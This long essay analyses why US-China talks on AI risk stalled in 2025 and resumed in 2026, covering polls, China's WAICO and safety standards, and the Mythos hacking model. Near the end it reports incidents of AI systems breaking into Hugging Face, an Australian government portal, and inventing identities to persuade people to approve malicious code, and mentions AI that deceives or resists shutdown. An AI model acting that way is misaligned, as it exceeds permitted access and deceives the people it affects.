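American officials who distrust deals with China often cite two precedents. The earlier one is China's entry into the World Trade Organization (WTO) in December 2001. China promised to cut tariffs, open industries such as banking and telecommunications to foreign companies, protect intellectual property, and stop requiring foreign investors to hand over technology as a condition of investing. The United States gave up its yearly review of whether Chinese goods should keep normal tariff rates.

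China did cut its tariffs, and its exports to the United States soared. Many American factory towns lost jobs to the competition, while American companies complained that Chinese officials still pressed them for technology and subsidised their rivals. In January 2018 the first Trump administration told Congress that the United States had been wrong to support China's entry into the World Trade Organization on the terms it had accepted. Democrats share much of this complaint. On the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Sullivan accused China of heavily subsidising strategic industries and flooding foreign markets with cheap goods.

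The 2015 cyber agreement was much narrower. Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the online theft of trade secrets to help its own companies. They also set up a hotline and regular high-level talks on cybercrime. The theft soon resumed, as Toner recalled, and by 2018 American officials were publicly accusing China of breaking the agreement. The promise did not cover spying on governments or preparing for sabotage, so it did not apply to Volt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that planted malicious software in American critical infrastructure and that Sullivan dealt with in office.

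The Los Angeles Times report connects the two cases through a suspicion that China negotiates by saying it is behind, asking for allowances on that account, and getting an agreement that Washington later decides was bad for American companies. China trails in advanced AI, so it could do this again. The report found that even at Anthropic, which has championed diplomacy, some people fear that Beijing could use talks to constrain American companies just as they are succeeding.

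Friends of Sebastian Mallaby who had served in government told him that they had tried talking to China, that it was untrustworthy, and that the United States would be "taken advantage of". In an interview with The Wire China, Mallaby answers that Washington did not trust Nikita Khrushchev either, yet it worked with the Soviet Union to create the International Atomic Energy Agency and later a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. He concedes that the comparison has limits. Jack Goldsmith of Harvard Law School pointed out to him that everyone can recognise a nuclear weapon, whereas a treaty on AI would have to separate acceptable from unacceptable uses of the same technology.

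Both precedents are good reasons to be careful about terms. At the WTO, China received a large and lasting benefit, and the United States then struggled to enforce the promises China had made in return. The cyber agreement depended on conduct that is easy to hide. A meeting to compare safety tests, or an emergency hotline, would give China much less to exploit, though Americans could still reveal too much at such a meeting.

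This distrust also doesn't explain the timing. Officials under both Biden and Trump knew about the two cases, yet Biden's sought talks and Trump's concluded a trade deal with Xi at Busan that depended on Chinese promises.

Mallaby reports another belief that may have mattered more. Some people in the American government were certain that China had no interest in AI safety and that there was therefore nobody to talk to. Mallaby had about 30 conversations during an eight-day visit to China, and people raised the subject without prompting. His Chinese translator warned him not to make too much of this, because the Communist Party had little interest in anything but accelerating. Mallaby's sample was small, and he was on a book tour about AI, which attracts people who already think about the subject. But if he is right that American officials travelled to China less after the pandemic, many of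 them were relying on old impressions.

### What the voters wanted

Politicians have little to gain by seeming friendly to Xi. In YouGov's *U.S.-China Relations* (2026), a May survey of 1,068 adult citizens, 16% had a favourable opinion of him and 44% an unfavourable one. The same month, the think tank American Compass surveyed 1,000 Americans with YouGov and found that they saw China as a rival or adversary rather than an ally or potential partner. Yet 59% of them thought the opening of markets between the two countries was mostly positive, a more favourable view than Washington's.

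The public was more cautious about AI itself than the administration was. AP-NORC (2026) interviewed 2,140 adults in late September, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly less than half said the same of competing with China.

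Poll answers vary with the wording, especially when the question mentions falling behind. Gallup's 2025 survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people only to weigh safety against speed. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* and the Politico Poll summarised in Goddard's *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (2026) both mentioned the risk of losing the lead. So did an older survey by America's New Majority Project.

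| Poll | What respondents had to weigh | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025, US adults | Keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | 80% for the rules, 9% for speed |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026, US adults | Independent safety standards for AI companies, even if they slow development | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| Change Research, April 2026, voters | Stricter rules, even at the risk of losing America's lead | A majority for stricter rules |
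| Goddard on the Politico Poll, September 2026 | Slowing down to reduce the risk, and potentially falling behind | Split, with Trump's voters especially keen to keep the lead |
| America's New Majority Project, 2024 | Limits on AI or the fastest development, after considering the threat of Chinese leadership | 50% for limits, 33% for speed |

In the 2024 survey, support for the fastest development rose 14 points after respondents considered China. The Politico result is more striking because 63% of the same respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Many people evidently believe in the danger and still hesitate to let another country get ahead. More than a third of Americans think China already leads the world in AI, according to *More Americans think China is world leader in AI, new survey reveals* (Seth, 2026), which reports on a June survey by the Pew Research Center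 (2026).

None of these questions was about an agreement with China. The University of Maryland came closer when it asked about a treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons, with an international agency to enforce it. After reading arguments on both sides, including that enemies might use such weapons anyway, 74% of respondents favoured the treaty, with almost no difference between Republicans and Democrats. But people can support a treaty without trusting China to keep it, and in the 2024 survey only 4% of Americans had a great deal of trust in the Chinese Communist Party to comply.

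Public opinion therefore gave the administration room to hold talks about risk, but less room to make a deal that seemed to surrender the American lead. All of these polls from Trump's second term except Gallup's date from 2026, so they offer little evidence of what officials believed voters wanted in early 2025. Fear of seeming soft on China may have restrained members of Congress, but it is a poor explanation for Trump, who met Xi in Busan, went to Beijing and then received him in Washington.

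### What the companies wanted

Business groups liked the turn away from safety. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, welcomed Vance's speech as a "much-needed paradigm shift". Some opponents of regulation also cited competition with China. *People around the world see a winner on AI* (2026) quotes a speaker on Fox Business who warned that an "FDA for AI", which would approve AI systems before release as the FDA does medicines, could make the US lose the race. Graylin recalls an interview in which two heads of leading labs, Demis Hassabis of Google and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, said they would like to slow down but could not, because China would not.

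Graylin replies that China already regulates AI more heavily than the United States or Europe. By his account, the Cyberspace Administration has checked 700 or 800 models before release, and the law can hold labs liable for harm. These rules haven't slowed Chinese companies much, so he thinks American companies could manage under some regulation too. This answers the claim that any regulation would make the United States lose the AI race, but it is less reassuring about the gravest dangers, because Chinese rules have dealt largely with political content and social harms. Matt Sheehan said on ChinaTalk that Chinese labs tested for severe risks far less than American labs, which had done much of their testing voluntarily.

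If Chinese competition really is what prevents American labs from being careful, those labs have a strong reason to want an agreement with China. Hassabis accepts this in principle, according to Mallaby, who wrote a book about him. Hassabis suggested the Bletchley summit, and he believes safety rules work only if everyone adopts them. But he doubts a deal is achievable, and he worries about espionage and distillation. He thinks the next best option is to stay ahead of China.

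Anthropic supported diplomacy more openly, though Amodei had also imagined it on very unequal terms. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed that democracies use export controls to keep their lead, build an alliance, and eventually persuade China to give up competing with them in exchange for AI's benefits. Labenz, who read the proposal to Sullivan, thought it amounted to regime change, which Sullivan said should not be an American aim. By May 2026, people in the industry were giving the White House more modest advice, to seek narrow deals on particular risks, like the sentence on nuclear weapons.

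The companies had influence over the administration. That spring Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, alarmed after a meeting with bank leaders, privately advised that the government review new models before release. Silicon Valley protested, and the White House soon issued a memo promising that reviews would be voluntary. The Los Angeles Times report on this episode mentions no company that lobbied against talks with China. Industry pressure helps explain why the administration disliked safety rules at home, but it probably affected diplomacy only indirectly.

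### Which explanation fits the change of 2026

In spring 2026 Anthropic revealed Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities, and within weeks American officials wanted a channel to Beijing. This shift is a rough test of the explanations, because most of the conditions had stayed the same. Trump still opposed slowing AI down for fear that China would gain, as Ortutay and Sanders reported months later. Washington's views of the WTO and the cyber agreement had not changed. The Quinnipiac University Poll also found that about the same share of Americans in September as in March expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives.

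Officials had changed their view of the danger. Gewirtz attributes the reversal to Mythos, and here the evidence comes from serving officials as well as Biden's former staff. The serving officials told the Los Angeles Times that shared alarm over the model had prompted the discussions. Sheehan's impression was that the Americans, not the Chinese, had put AI on the agenda. Jordan Schneider said on ChinaTalk that the administration had been able to dismiss the subject for a year and a half because it "wasn't really all that pressing".

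Trump's visit to Beijing that May also gave officials a chance to raise AI, but they had apparently not raised it at Busan, where they had a chance too. The dismissal of AI safety is therefore the best explanation of why the Americans stopped asking in 2025. The belief in a race persisted after Mythos, which helps explain why, when they started asking again, they asked for a line of communication and not for limits on AI.

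## Why did Beijing not press for talks?

When the Americans stopped asking for talks, there is no public sign that Chinese officials asked instead, apart from Xi's passing mention of AI at Busan. They had been the reluctant side under Biden too. Gewirtz recalled on ChinaTalk that they first gave the Americans "the cold shoulder" because they resented the export controls and the growing competition over AI. In his view, they later agreed because other countries expected the two strongest powers to lead and China would give up little by meeting. If those were its reasons, Beijing had no strong motive to revive the talks when Washington lost interest.

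### Safety as a trap

In *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, Sullivan says that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". The article gives an example from the Geneva talks. According to four unnamed attendees, the Chinese delegation dismissed worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and quickly turned to export controls.

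The controls make this suspicion easy to understand. Since 2022 the United States has openly cited national security as a reason to slow China's AI. When Americans then propose limits for the sake of safety, a Chinese official may suspect that the aim is still to slow China. The grievance is older than the controls. In 2018 the first Trump administration imposed sanctions on the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE. Within weeks Xi told leading scientists that China could not obtain, buy or beg for core technologies such as semiconductors, as Kristy Loke recounts in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a set of reports from that year's World AI Conference in Shanghai.

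The most detailed account of Chinese objections is Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, whose author has taken part in unofficial talks. Some Chinese observers believe the United States proposes negotiations and guardrails when its lead is small and relies on pressure when its lead is large. They would therefore see even a friendly American invitation as a sign that the United States fears losing its lead.

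Chinese experts also worry that joint testing of models would let American intelligence study Chinese companies. They doubt that American promises will last, since Congress or a new president could drop an agreement and then use China's concessions as evidence against China. Americans have similar doubts about Chinese promises, and cite the WTO and the 2015 cyber agreement. The United States did little to ease Chinese doubts when it left China out of a meeting of national AI safety institutes it hosted in San Francisco later in 2024.

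The suspicion continued after the decision to resume talks. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. Xi told the Shanghai conference in July 2026 that countries should oppose "overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI", a line that *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated* (Sheehan, 2026) calls "a not too subtle dig at the US".

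China's leaders resent the US export controls, but they don't simply want the chips back. Alvin Wang Graylin found in Shanghai that tariffs had faded as a grievance, and that the most common request was for the United States to take Chinese companies off its sanctions and export-control lists. Alibaba and Tencent were lobbying for this, while Huawei had accepted that it would stay listed. Gewirtz explains that Chinese labs wanted to buy Nvidia chips, but China's own regulators stopped them because they feared the United States could use that dependence as leverage.

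This distrust was probably the main reason China resisted American proposals for limits, but it is a weaker explanation of why China did not ask for a meeting. China accepted both the talks with Biden's officials and the sentence on nuclear weapons while the chip controls were in force, and a meeting was also a chance to protest against the controls. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that China saw the Geneva talks largely as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier talks on climate. In 2025 China could use trade negotiations both to protest against the controls and to steady the relationship, so its officials may have felt little need for a separate meeting on AI.

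### Many races instead of one

Chinese officials also had a different idea of what AI was for. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese believe in "no single race, but multiple races". On this view, American companies are trying to build AGI, while China wants to spread existing AI through manufacturing, robotics and the rest of its economy.

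The main evidence against a secret Chinese AGI project is the AI Plus plan, a national strategy to bring AI into industry, science and government. Selina Xu, a technology analyst, pointed out on a 2025 podcast from the Center for Humane Technology that the plan does not mention AGI. Matt Sheehan added that it directs local officials to subsidise companies with useful applications. If China were secretly gathering its scarce chips for one enormous project, it would make little sense to have local officials use them in hospitals and factories.

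Sheehan thinks the Party has tended to handle new technologies in the same order since the early internet. It first makes sure that a technology cannot threaten its control of information, then uses it to modernise the economy, and only later deals with the wider effects on society. With AI, he told ChinaTalk, the first stage ran from 2021 to 2023 and produced rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and chatbots. AI Plus belongs to the second stage. The third was only beginning in April 2026, when regulators finished rules on human-like AI companions. Catastrophic risks would come late in this sequence, whatever officials privately thought of them.

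Chinese officials knew that people might lose control of AI, but the risk seemed remote to them. Sullivan said the Chinese found American talk of extreme risks "a bit abstract" and not very relevant to how they expected to use AI. Chinese experts could reach the same view on their own. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged that people might lose control of AGI but ranked the risk as a medium-to-low priority because it thought this was unlikely to happen soon.

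Sheehan says people in Silicon Valley doubt that China is so uninterested in AGI. They are so sure AGI will transform the world that they suspect China's talk of applications is a "fake out" to hide an AGI programme in the mountains. He thinks this unlikely but does not rule it out. Xu doubts anyone could smuggle in enough chips for such a project without Nvidia or an intelligence agency noticing.

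Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and took part in the Geneva talks, has a more serious objection. He doubts that China lacks interest in AGI or that it was unaware of the risks. He thinks China fell behind because it lacked computing power and later presented its lag as a choice. He notes that Chinese technologists follow American AI closely, that many were impressed by Mythos "to the point of despair", and that heads of leading labs had complained openly about their shortage of computing power.

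More recent evidence partly supports him. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, writes in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* (2026) that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, and Z.ai co-founder Tang Jie have begun to speak publicly about AGI. Graylin reports that DeepSeek is now partly state-owned and is teaching its models to handle more than text because it thinks AGI requires this. But he also found that Chinese labs generally define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several. Few expect the sudden leap to superintelligence that worries many Americans.

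Remler's evidence is mostly about engineers and companies, while Kennedy and Sheehan mostly describe the government. Both accounts can be true, since some labs want AGI badly and the state has not organised the country around it. In May 2026 Sheehan compared OpenAI's valuation of nearly $800 billion with about $20 billion for leading Chinese AI companies on the stock market. A government that believed the first country to reach AGI would win everything would presumably have done more to close that gap. But Remler is right that a country short of chips would talk about applications whether or not it preferred them. China's priorities may change if it gets more chips.

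The dispute matters for diplomacy because it affects who seems responsible for the danger. If only American companies are trying to build AGI, Chinese officials can reasonably ask why China should help restrain it. Geopolitechs reports that Chinese experts make this argument in unofficial talks. They say the United States should regulate its own companies first, since it has no general federal law on AI. The Americans reply that state and consumer laws apply to AI, and that an accident in the United States would quickly affect China too.

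### Negotiating from behind

Chinese labs trailed American ones throughout this period, which made the danger easier to dismiss. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group writes in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of comments published at Stanford University, that while Chinese models lagged, decision makers gave low priority to the safety of the underlying models and thought regulating applications was enough. She sees more interest in safety now that Chinese models are nearing the frontier.

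A country that is behind also has reasons to be careful about what it signs. An agreement to stop at today's level would leave the United States ahead, and no American government would offer one that slowed only the leader, though that would suit China very well. China could therefore wait until its labs had caught up, or ask for something in return for promises about safety. Some of the people Graylin met in Shanghai came close to proposing such an exchange. They argued that if Americans really cared about safety, they would let China have more computing power, because labs that are short of it cut corners on testing.

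There is less direct evidence that China was deliberately waiting, and no Chinese official has said so on the record. The closest evidence is Sullivan's account that Xi and his foreign minister, Wang Yi, accepted the need for cooperation but were much less hurried than the Americans and expected the process to take a long time. That could have been a bargaining tactic, or they could simply have been less worried. China's position also improved in January 2025, when DeepSeek released a surprisingly cheap and capable model, yet China still did not request talks. Its weaker position may have made Chinese officials wary of limits, but their low sense of urgency better explains why they did not press for talks.

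### China's own forums

Beijing spoke publicly about AI in 2025. On 21 January, the day after Trump took office, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned the World Economic Forum in Davos against "reckless competition among countries" and called the danger a "gray rhino", meaning an obvious threat that people ignore. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes him. MIRI wants an international halt to superintelligence, so it has reason to collect encouraging quotations, but Ding made these remarks in public. He offered to negotiate "robust rules" with all countries under the United Nations, but did not propose talks with the United States alone.

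This had been China's approach since October 2023, when Xi put forward the Global AI Governance Initiative. Chinese officials have repeated three of its ideas ever since: that AI must stay under human control, that countries should discuss within the UN an international institution to govern it, and that no one should form "exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI". The last was plainly aimed at the United States and its allies.

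In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang added a Global AI Governance Action Plan and proposed a new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on that year's Shanghai conference found that the plan made detailed proposals on safety but left it unclear how anyone would carry them out. The details of WAICO were also vague.

Twenty-nine countries founded WAICO a year later, signing the agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, and eight more joined soon afterwards, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). Most members are in Asia, Africa and Latin America. Caixin Global's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026) lists Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia among the founders, but no major Western democracy. WAICO has its headquarters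 in Shanghai and is outside the UN system, although its members promise to follow the purposes of the UN Charter and the UN secretary-general attended the signing.

So far WAICO is mainly a way to help developing countries use AI. Xi announced 5,000 training places over five years, centres for AI applications with regional bodies such as the African Union, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. Sheehan thinks the training could be very modest and expects less follow-through than on the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme, because the government has less money now. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China notes in the DigiChina collection that China's earlier attempts to found organisations for governing technology were not especially successful. She considers this offer more attractive than most because many countries cannot afford the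 best American models, but she wants to see a broader range of members before she considers it a success.

Analysts disagree about whether WAICO will compete with the UN. The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva ten days before the signing, and the secretary-general used it to promote a fund for skills and affordable computing power in poorer countries. WAICO's programme is very similar. Graylin concludes that China intends WAICO as a rival to the UN, but that the work of the two could fit together.

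Neither body is well suited to the dangers that worried American officials. The United States is not in WAICO, and most UN members have no frontier lab. But in these forums China can speak for developing countries, many of which agree with it, whereas in a meeting with the United States it has to answer for its own models. Geopolitechs also mentions a worry in Beijing that a "G2" of the two AI powers would damage China's role as a representative of the developing world. In Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports talks with the United States on specific dangers but says that a few technological powers must not run AI governance as a closed club.

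These preferences made bilateral talks less valuable to China and gave its diplomats plenty of other work on AI while the United States was not seeking talks. China still agreed to a dialogue with Trump two months before it founded WAICO.

### What people in China can discuss

Americans often explain the dangers of AI by describing a terrorist who uses it to build a biological weapon. That scenario is hard to discuss publicly in China. Jordan Schneider said on ChinaTalk that people cannot openly discuss organised crime or terrorism on Chinese social media unless the authorities have already announced arrests. Specialists do talk about these subjects in private.

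In the same conversation, Sheehan suggested that China has been more sceptical that foreign terrorists would use AI to make weapons because it feels less threatened by them than the United States does. He called the idea "half-baked", and Schneider and Gewirtz both rejected it. Gewirtz said that Xi's government is more obsessed with worst cases than any other he can think of. He thought Chinese officials had worried less about AI-made weapons because they doubted that AI added much to what people could already do, and that this belief might now be changing.

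Loss of control is a much less sensitive subject. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI might one day cause human extinction. State media covered his speech, so the authorities were evidently not trying to suppress the idea. In June 2025 Andrew Yao warned that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people. Censorship may have kept the public from pressing for action on terrorism and crime, and it makes official thinking harder to judge from outside. But the Chinese government does not usually wait for public pressure before it negotiates, so censorship is probably the least important of the explanations.

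### What was changing below the top

China's leaders did not take up the subject, but the people who write the country's technical standards paid it more attention. Their main document, the AI Safety Governance Framework, sets out the risks of AI and ways to reduce them. The standards committee TC260 and a computer emergency centre, both under the Cyberspace Administration, produced it with help from leading laboratories, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei.

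The first version appeared in September 2024. Sheehan calls it "super high level" and says that it had very little on what Americans would call AI safety. The second followed a year later, and Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, compare the two. The largest changes concerned:

- **Open-weight models.** The drafters warned that these would make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models". It was the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risk, though the only remedy they offered was to assess flaws more carefully.
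- **Weapons.** They wrote that terrorists might obtain knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons through AI, and advised developers to remove sensitive material from training data.
- **Loss of control.** A new appendix began with the principle that humans must keep the final decision. The drafters suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations.
- **Jobs.** The 2024 version had a vague remark about changing views on employment. In 2025 the drafters predicted a significant fall in demand for traditional labour.

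The framework is not binding, and it covers nearly 30 risks without ranking them. But it is better evidence of what Chinese specialists think than a speech to foreigners would be, because the Cyberspace Administration released it at a domestic cybersecurity event, and the 2024 version led to a draft plan for technical standards within four months.

Sheehan recalled on ChinaTalk that he had asked some of the people involved what the new passages on safety meant. They told him that safety was on the agenda and they were thinking about it, but "we don't know what we think about it at this point". That was in September 2025. This is one researcher's report of private conversations, but it fits the public record well. Officials who have not decided how serious a danger is have little to propose to a foreign government, and committing themselves too early is risky.

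China was also gaining people who could discuss the subject in technical detail. The most important group is at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-supported institute led by Zhou Bowen. It trains its own large models, so its staff know firsthand how such systems work. It also runs OpenCompass, a platform with hundreds of tests for AI models. Tests for extreme risks are still early in both countries and mostly lack common standards, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Paul Triolo, who heard Zhou speak in Shanghai, considers the laboratory perhaps the most capable evaluator of frontier models in China. But its own models compete with those it might test, and Triolo found little public evidence that it can legally demand to see a company's model before release.

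In spring 2026 TC260 made Zhou the head of a new working group on AI safety standards. The group started with 89 member organisations, including the Chinese branches of Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, according to SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026* (2026). By May it was discussing 16 proposed national standards, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). The first two that will be mandatory cover human-like chatbots and AI agents. The one on agents would require human intervention in high-risk operations and a way to shut the agent down in an emergency. These are useful precautions against loss of control, but they concern products already in use, and neither standard covers testing the most capable models for the dangers that American officials had raised.

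Company practice lagged behind the documents. Thorbecke cites Concordia AI figures showing that only five of the ten leading Chinese developers published safety test results with any model over the past year. Graylin was told that labs mostly treat safety as compliance with government rules, and that regulators still care mainly about controlling information. Triolo left the same conference more hopeful, because he thought Chinese debate focused much more on catastrophic risks than it had a year earlier. The two men had met different people. Graylin is describing labs and regulators, while Triolo spent much of his time with institutes that specialise in safety.

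Xi's own language changed as well. He warned about loss of control in January 2026 while speaking to the Politburo about future technologies in general, and in July he publicly applied the phrase to AI. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, says this was his first known use of it for AI specifically. She and Sheehan both caution that Chinese officials use the phrase for several things, including malfunctioning industrial machinery, so Xi may not have meant an AI that escapes human control. TC260's experts were more explicit in the third version of their framework, published in September 2026, which discusses AI that improves itself, deceives people and resists shutdown.

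Some well-connected Chinese figures had begun to call for official talks before the alarm over Mythos that spring. At Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state institution, called for the two governments to revive their dialogue. A month later, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic risks at the Munich Security Conference. Neither was speaking for the government. The public record suggests that it was still waiting for the Americans to ask for talks.

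## What changed in 2026, and what have the two governments agreed?

The Americans apparently did ask in the spring of 2026. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and AI came up each time. By early December their governments had agreed on a dialogue, held at least one session of official talks on AI, and promised to open a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. They had not announced that the channel was working, and there was no public sign of the session they had promised for November.

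### Mythos and Hugging Face

Anthropic's Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking, a danger American officials could measure. They could worry about what such a model might do to a bank without believing in superintelligence or liking the phrase "AI safety". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent shared the alarm and became the main American voice on AI talks with China, though he might have got the job anyway because he already ran the trade negotiations with Beijing.

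American officials most likely went to Beijing about an American company's model because they expected its hacking ability to spread beyond the United States. Chinese labs were only months behind, and if one of them released an open-weight model as good at hacking, neither government could take it back. Chinese officials also had reason to listen, since an American company now had a hacking tool that no Chinese lab could match.

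In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and the victims first blamed China. Mythos had already raised concern about what a person might do with a powerful model, and the break-in showed that a model could also cause an international incident without anyone intending one. Trump and Xi had agreed to a dialogue two months earlier, so the break-in cannot explain why the governments decided to talk. It may have prompted the Americans' next request, for a way to send alerts about AI incidents, but this is an inference from the timing and the subject.

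Other cases came to light before the September summit. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* mentions an Anthropic model that invented identities and contacted real people to persuade them to approve malicious code, and an OpenAI agent that got into an Australian government portal in June. OpenAI said the agent entered non-public parts of a Medicare statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise, and that there was no evidence it reached any individual's records. Australia is an American ally, and a Chinese ministry that found an American AI agent in its systems might be slower to believe that it was an exercise.

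### Beijing in May

Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May was the first by an American president since 2017, and it came at a tense moment. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) lists some of the quarrels. The State Department had sanctioned three Chinese firms over satellite images that helped Iran strike American forces. The Treasury had sanctioned Chinese refineries for buying Iranian oil, and Beijing had ordered companies not to comply. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had also written a memo accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies.

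Bessent nevertheless announced during the summit that the two countries would set up a protocol on AI safety. He said in an interview, reported in CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026), that the talks were possible because the United States was "in the lead". This is almost the opposite of the Chinese suspicion that Americans negotiate when their lead is small. Bessent's explanation suited an American audience that feared concessions, so it may not reveal much about his reasons, but it shows how the administration could defend talks at home while still believing that the two countries were in a race.

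The presidents left the details to their officials. The White House fact sheet of 17 May describes a broader aim, a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" based on fairness and reciprocity. Chinese officials use almost the same phrase but add "respect" to fairness and reciprocity. In September the Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called exchanges on AI "integral" to this kind of relationship, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). So Beijing presents the talks partly as a way to steady overall relations, much as it did with the Geneva meeting in 2024.

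Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, credited the summit with bringing AI into a "more pragmatic framework" for dialogue between the two countries. The specialists DigiChina consulted were less sure what the new channels would produce. They had some reason for doubt, since four months passed before the first known session on AI.

### A trade meeting in New York

That session took place in New York on Sunday 20 September, as part of the eighth round of economic and trade consultations. A few days earlier, Bessent had said the United States was open to discussing "shared risks" (Curi and Caputo, *Scoop*, 2026). Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese delegation, and Bessent led the American one, which included Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative. The Chinese account in China Daily covers trade first and AI in one short sentence at the end.

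China's commerce ministry later called this the two countries' "first dialogue on AI" under the trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It was the first only under that mechanism, since the governments had already met about AI in Geneva in 2024. The New York session is the most natural explanation for why both governments wrote a few days later about the "next" exchange.

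Little is known about the discussion. In *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, Stan (2026) reports that the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) also reports that Bessent focused on creating the channel. Neither describes what the Chinese delegation asked for in return.

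Technology specialists and diplomats led the delegations in Geneva, while tariff negotiators led them in New York. Bessent and He meet often and both report to presidents who care about the outcome, so AI can stay on the agenda without its own diplomatic process. But this also puts AI risk in the same talks as tariffs, rare earths and chips, and either side can try to trade concessions on one for concessions on another. Chinese officials turned to export controls in Geneva, and if they did so again, it would no longer be a change of subject.

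### Trump and Xi in Washington

Xi arrived in Washington on 23 September, during a public argument about whether AI companies were going too fast. The researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic and accused it and other labs of "gambling with our lives". The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX then called for stricter regulation of the most advanced AI. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, argued that this would require cooperation with China, though he also wanted to stop China from becoming the dominant AI power.

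Neither government liked this at first. Trump called the fears a "sick conspiracy" to give China an advantage, while Chinese leaders and state-backed media dismissed Amodei's warnings as "fearmongering" meant to help the United States. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* reports both reactions and finds that the rhetoric cooled before the summit, especially on the Chinese side.

On 22 September Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would reject any global mechanism to control AI. Two days later, hours before he met Xi, he posted that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is". He added that this was China's position too, and that "our guardrail is the DOJ" (the Department of Justice). He seems to have meant that prosecutors could deal with harm under existing law.

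The presidents then spent about 90 minutes in the Oval Office. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) quotes the Chinese Foreign Ministry's readout, in which Xi says the countries should "draw on each other’s strengths, not guard against each other", can jointly prevent the misuse of AI, and must keep it under human control. The ministry also attributes to Trump a remark he rarely makes in public: "AI concerns the future of humanity." The White House had not published its own readout by the next morning.

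Trump may well have said something like this, since politicians often speak more solemnly to a guest than to their followers. But the wording is the Chinese ministry's, and it fits Chinese policy better than his post from the same day does. The readout does not support his claim that China also wanted to leave AI exactly where it was. Xi proposed no new rules, but he called for joint action against misuse. Under the two presidents' positions, officials could still exchange information, because doing so would not require either side to accept a limit.

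### Two versions of the September agreement

The White House published a fact sheet late on Friday 25 September, and China's State Council published its text the next day. Each has three sentences on AI, and the two passages match almost clause for clause.

| Point | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
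| Its status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed to establish it |
| Its subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

Such close wording is a small achievement, since the two governments' accounts of Geneva and Busan did not match. This time officials had clearly worked on a common text.

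The dialogue has the same subject under either government's name for it. The White House also announced that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". China's government did not announce this in its own text, and Xi still says AI. Some news reports spell the American term as a single word, "superintelligence", which makes it sound as if the governments were negotiating only about machines far more intelligent than people, though nothing in either text suggests that.

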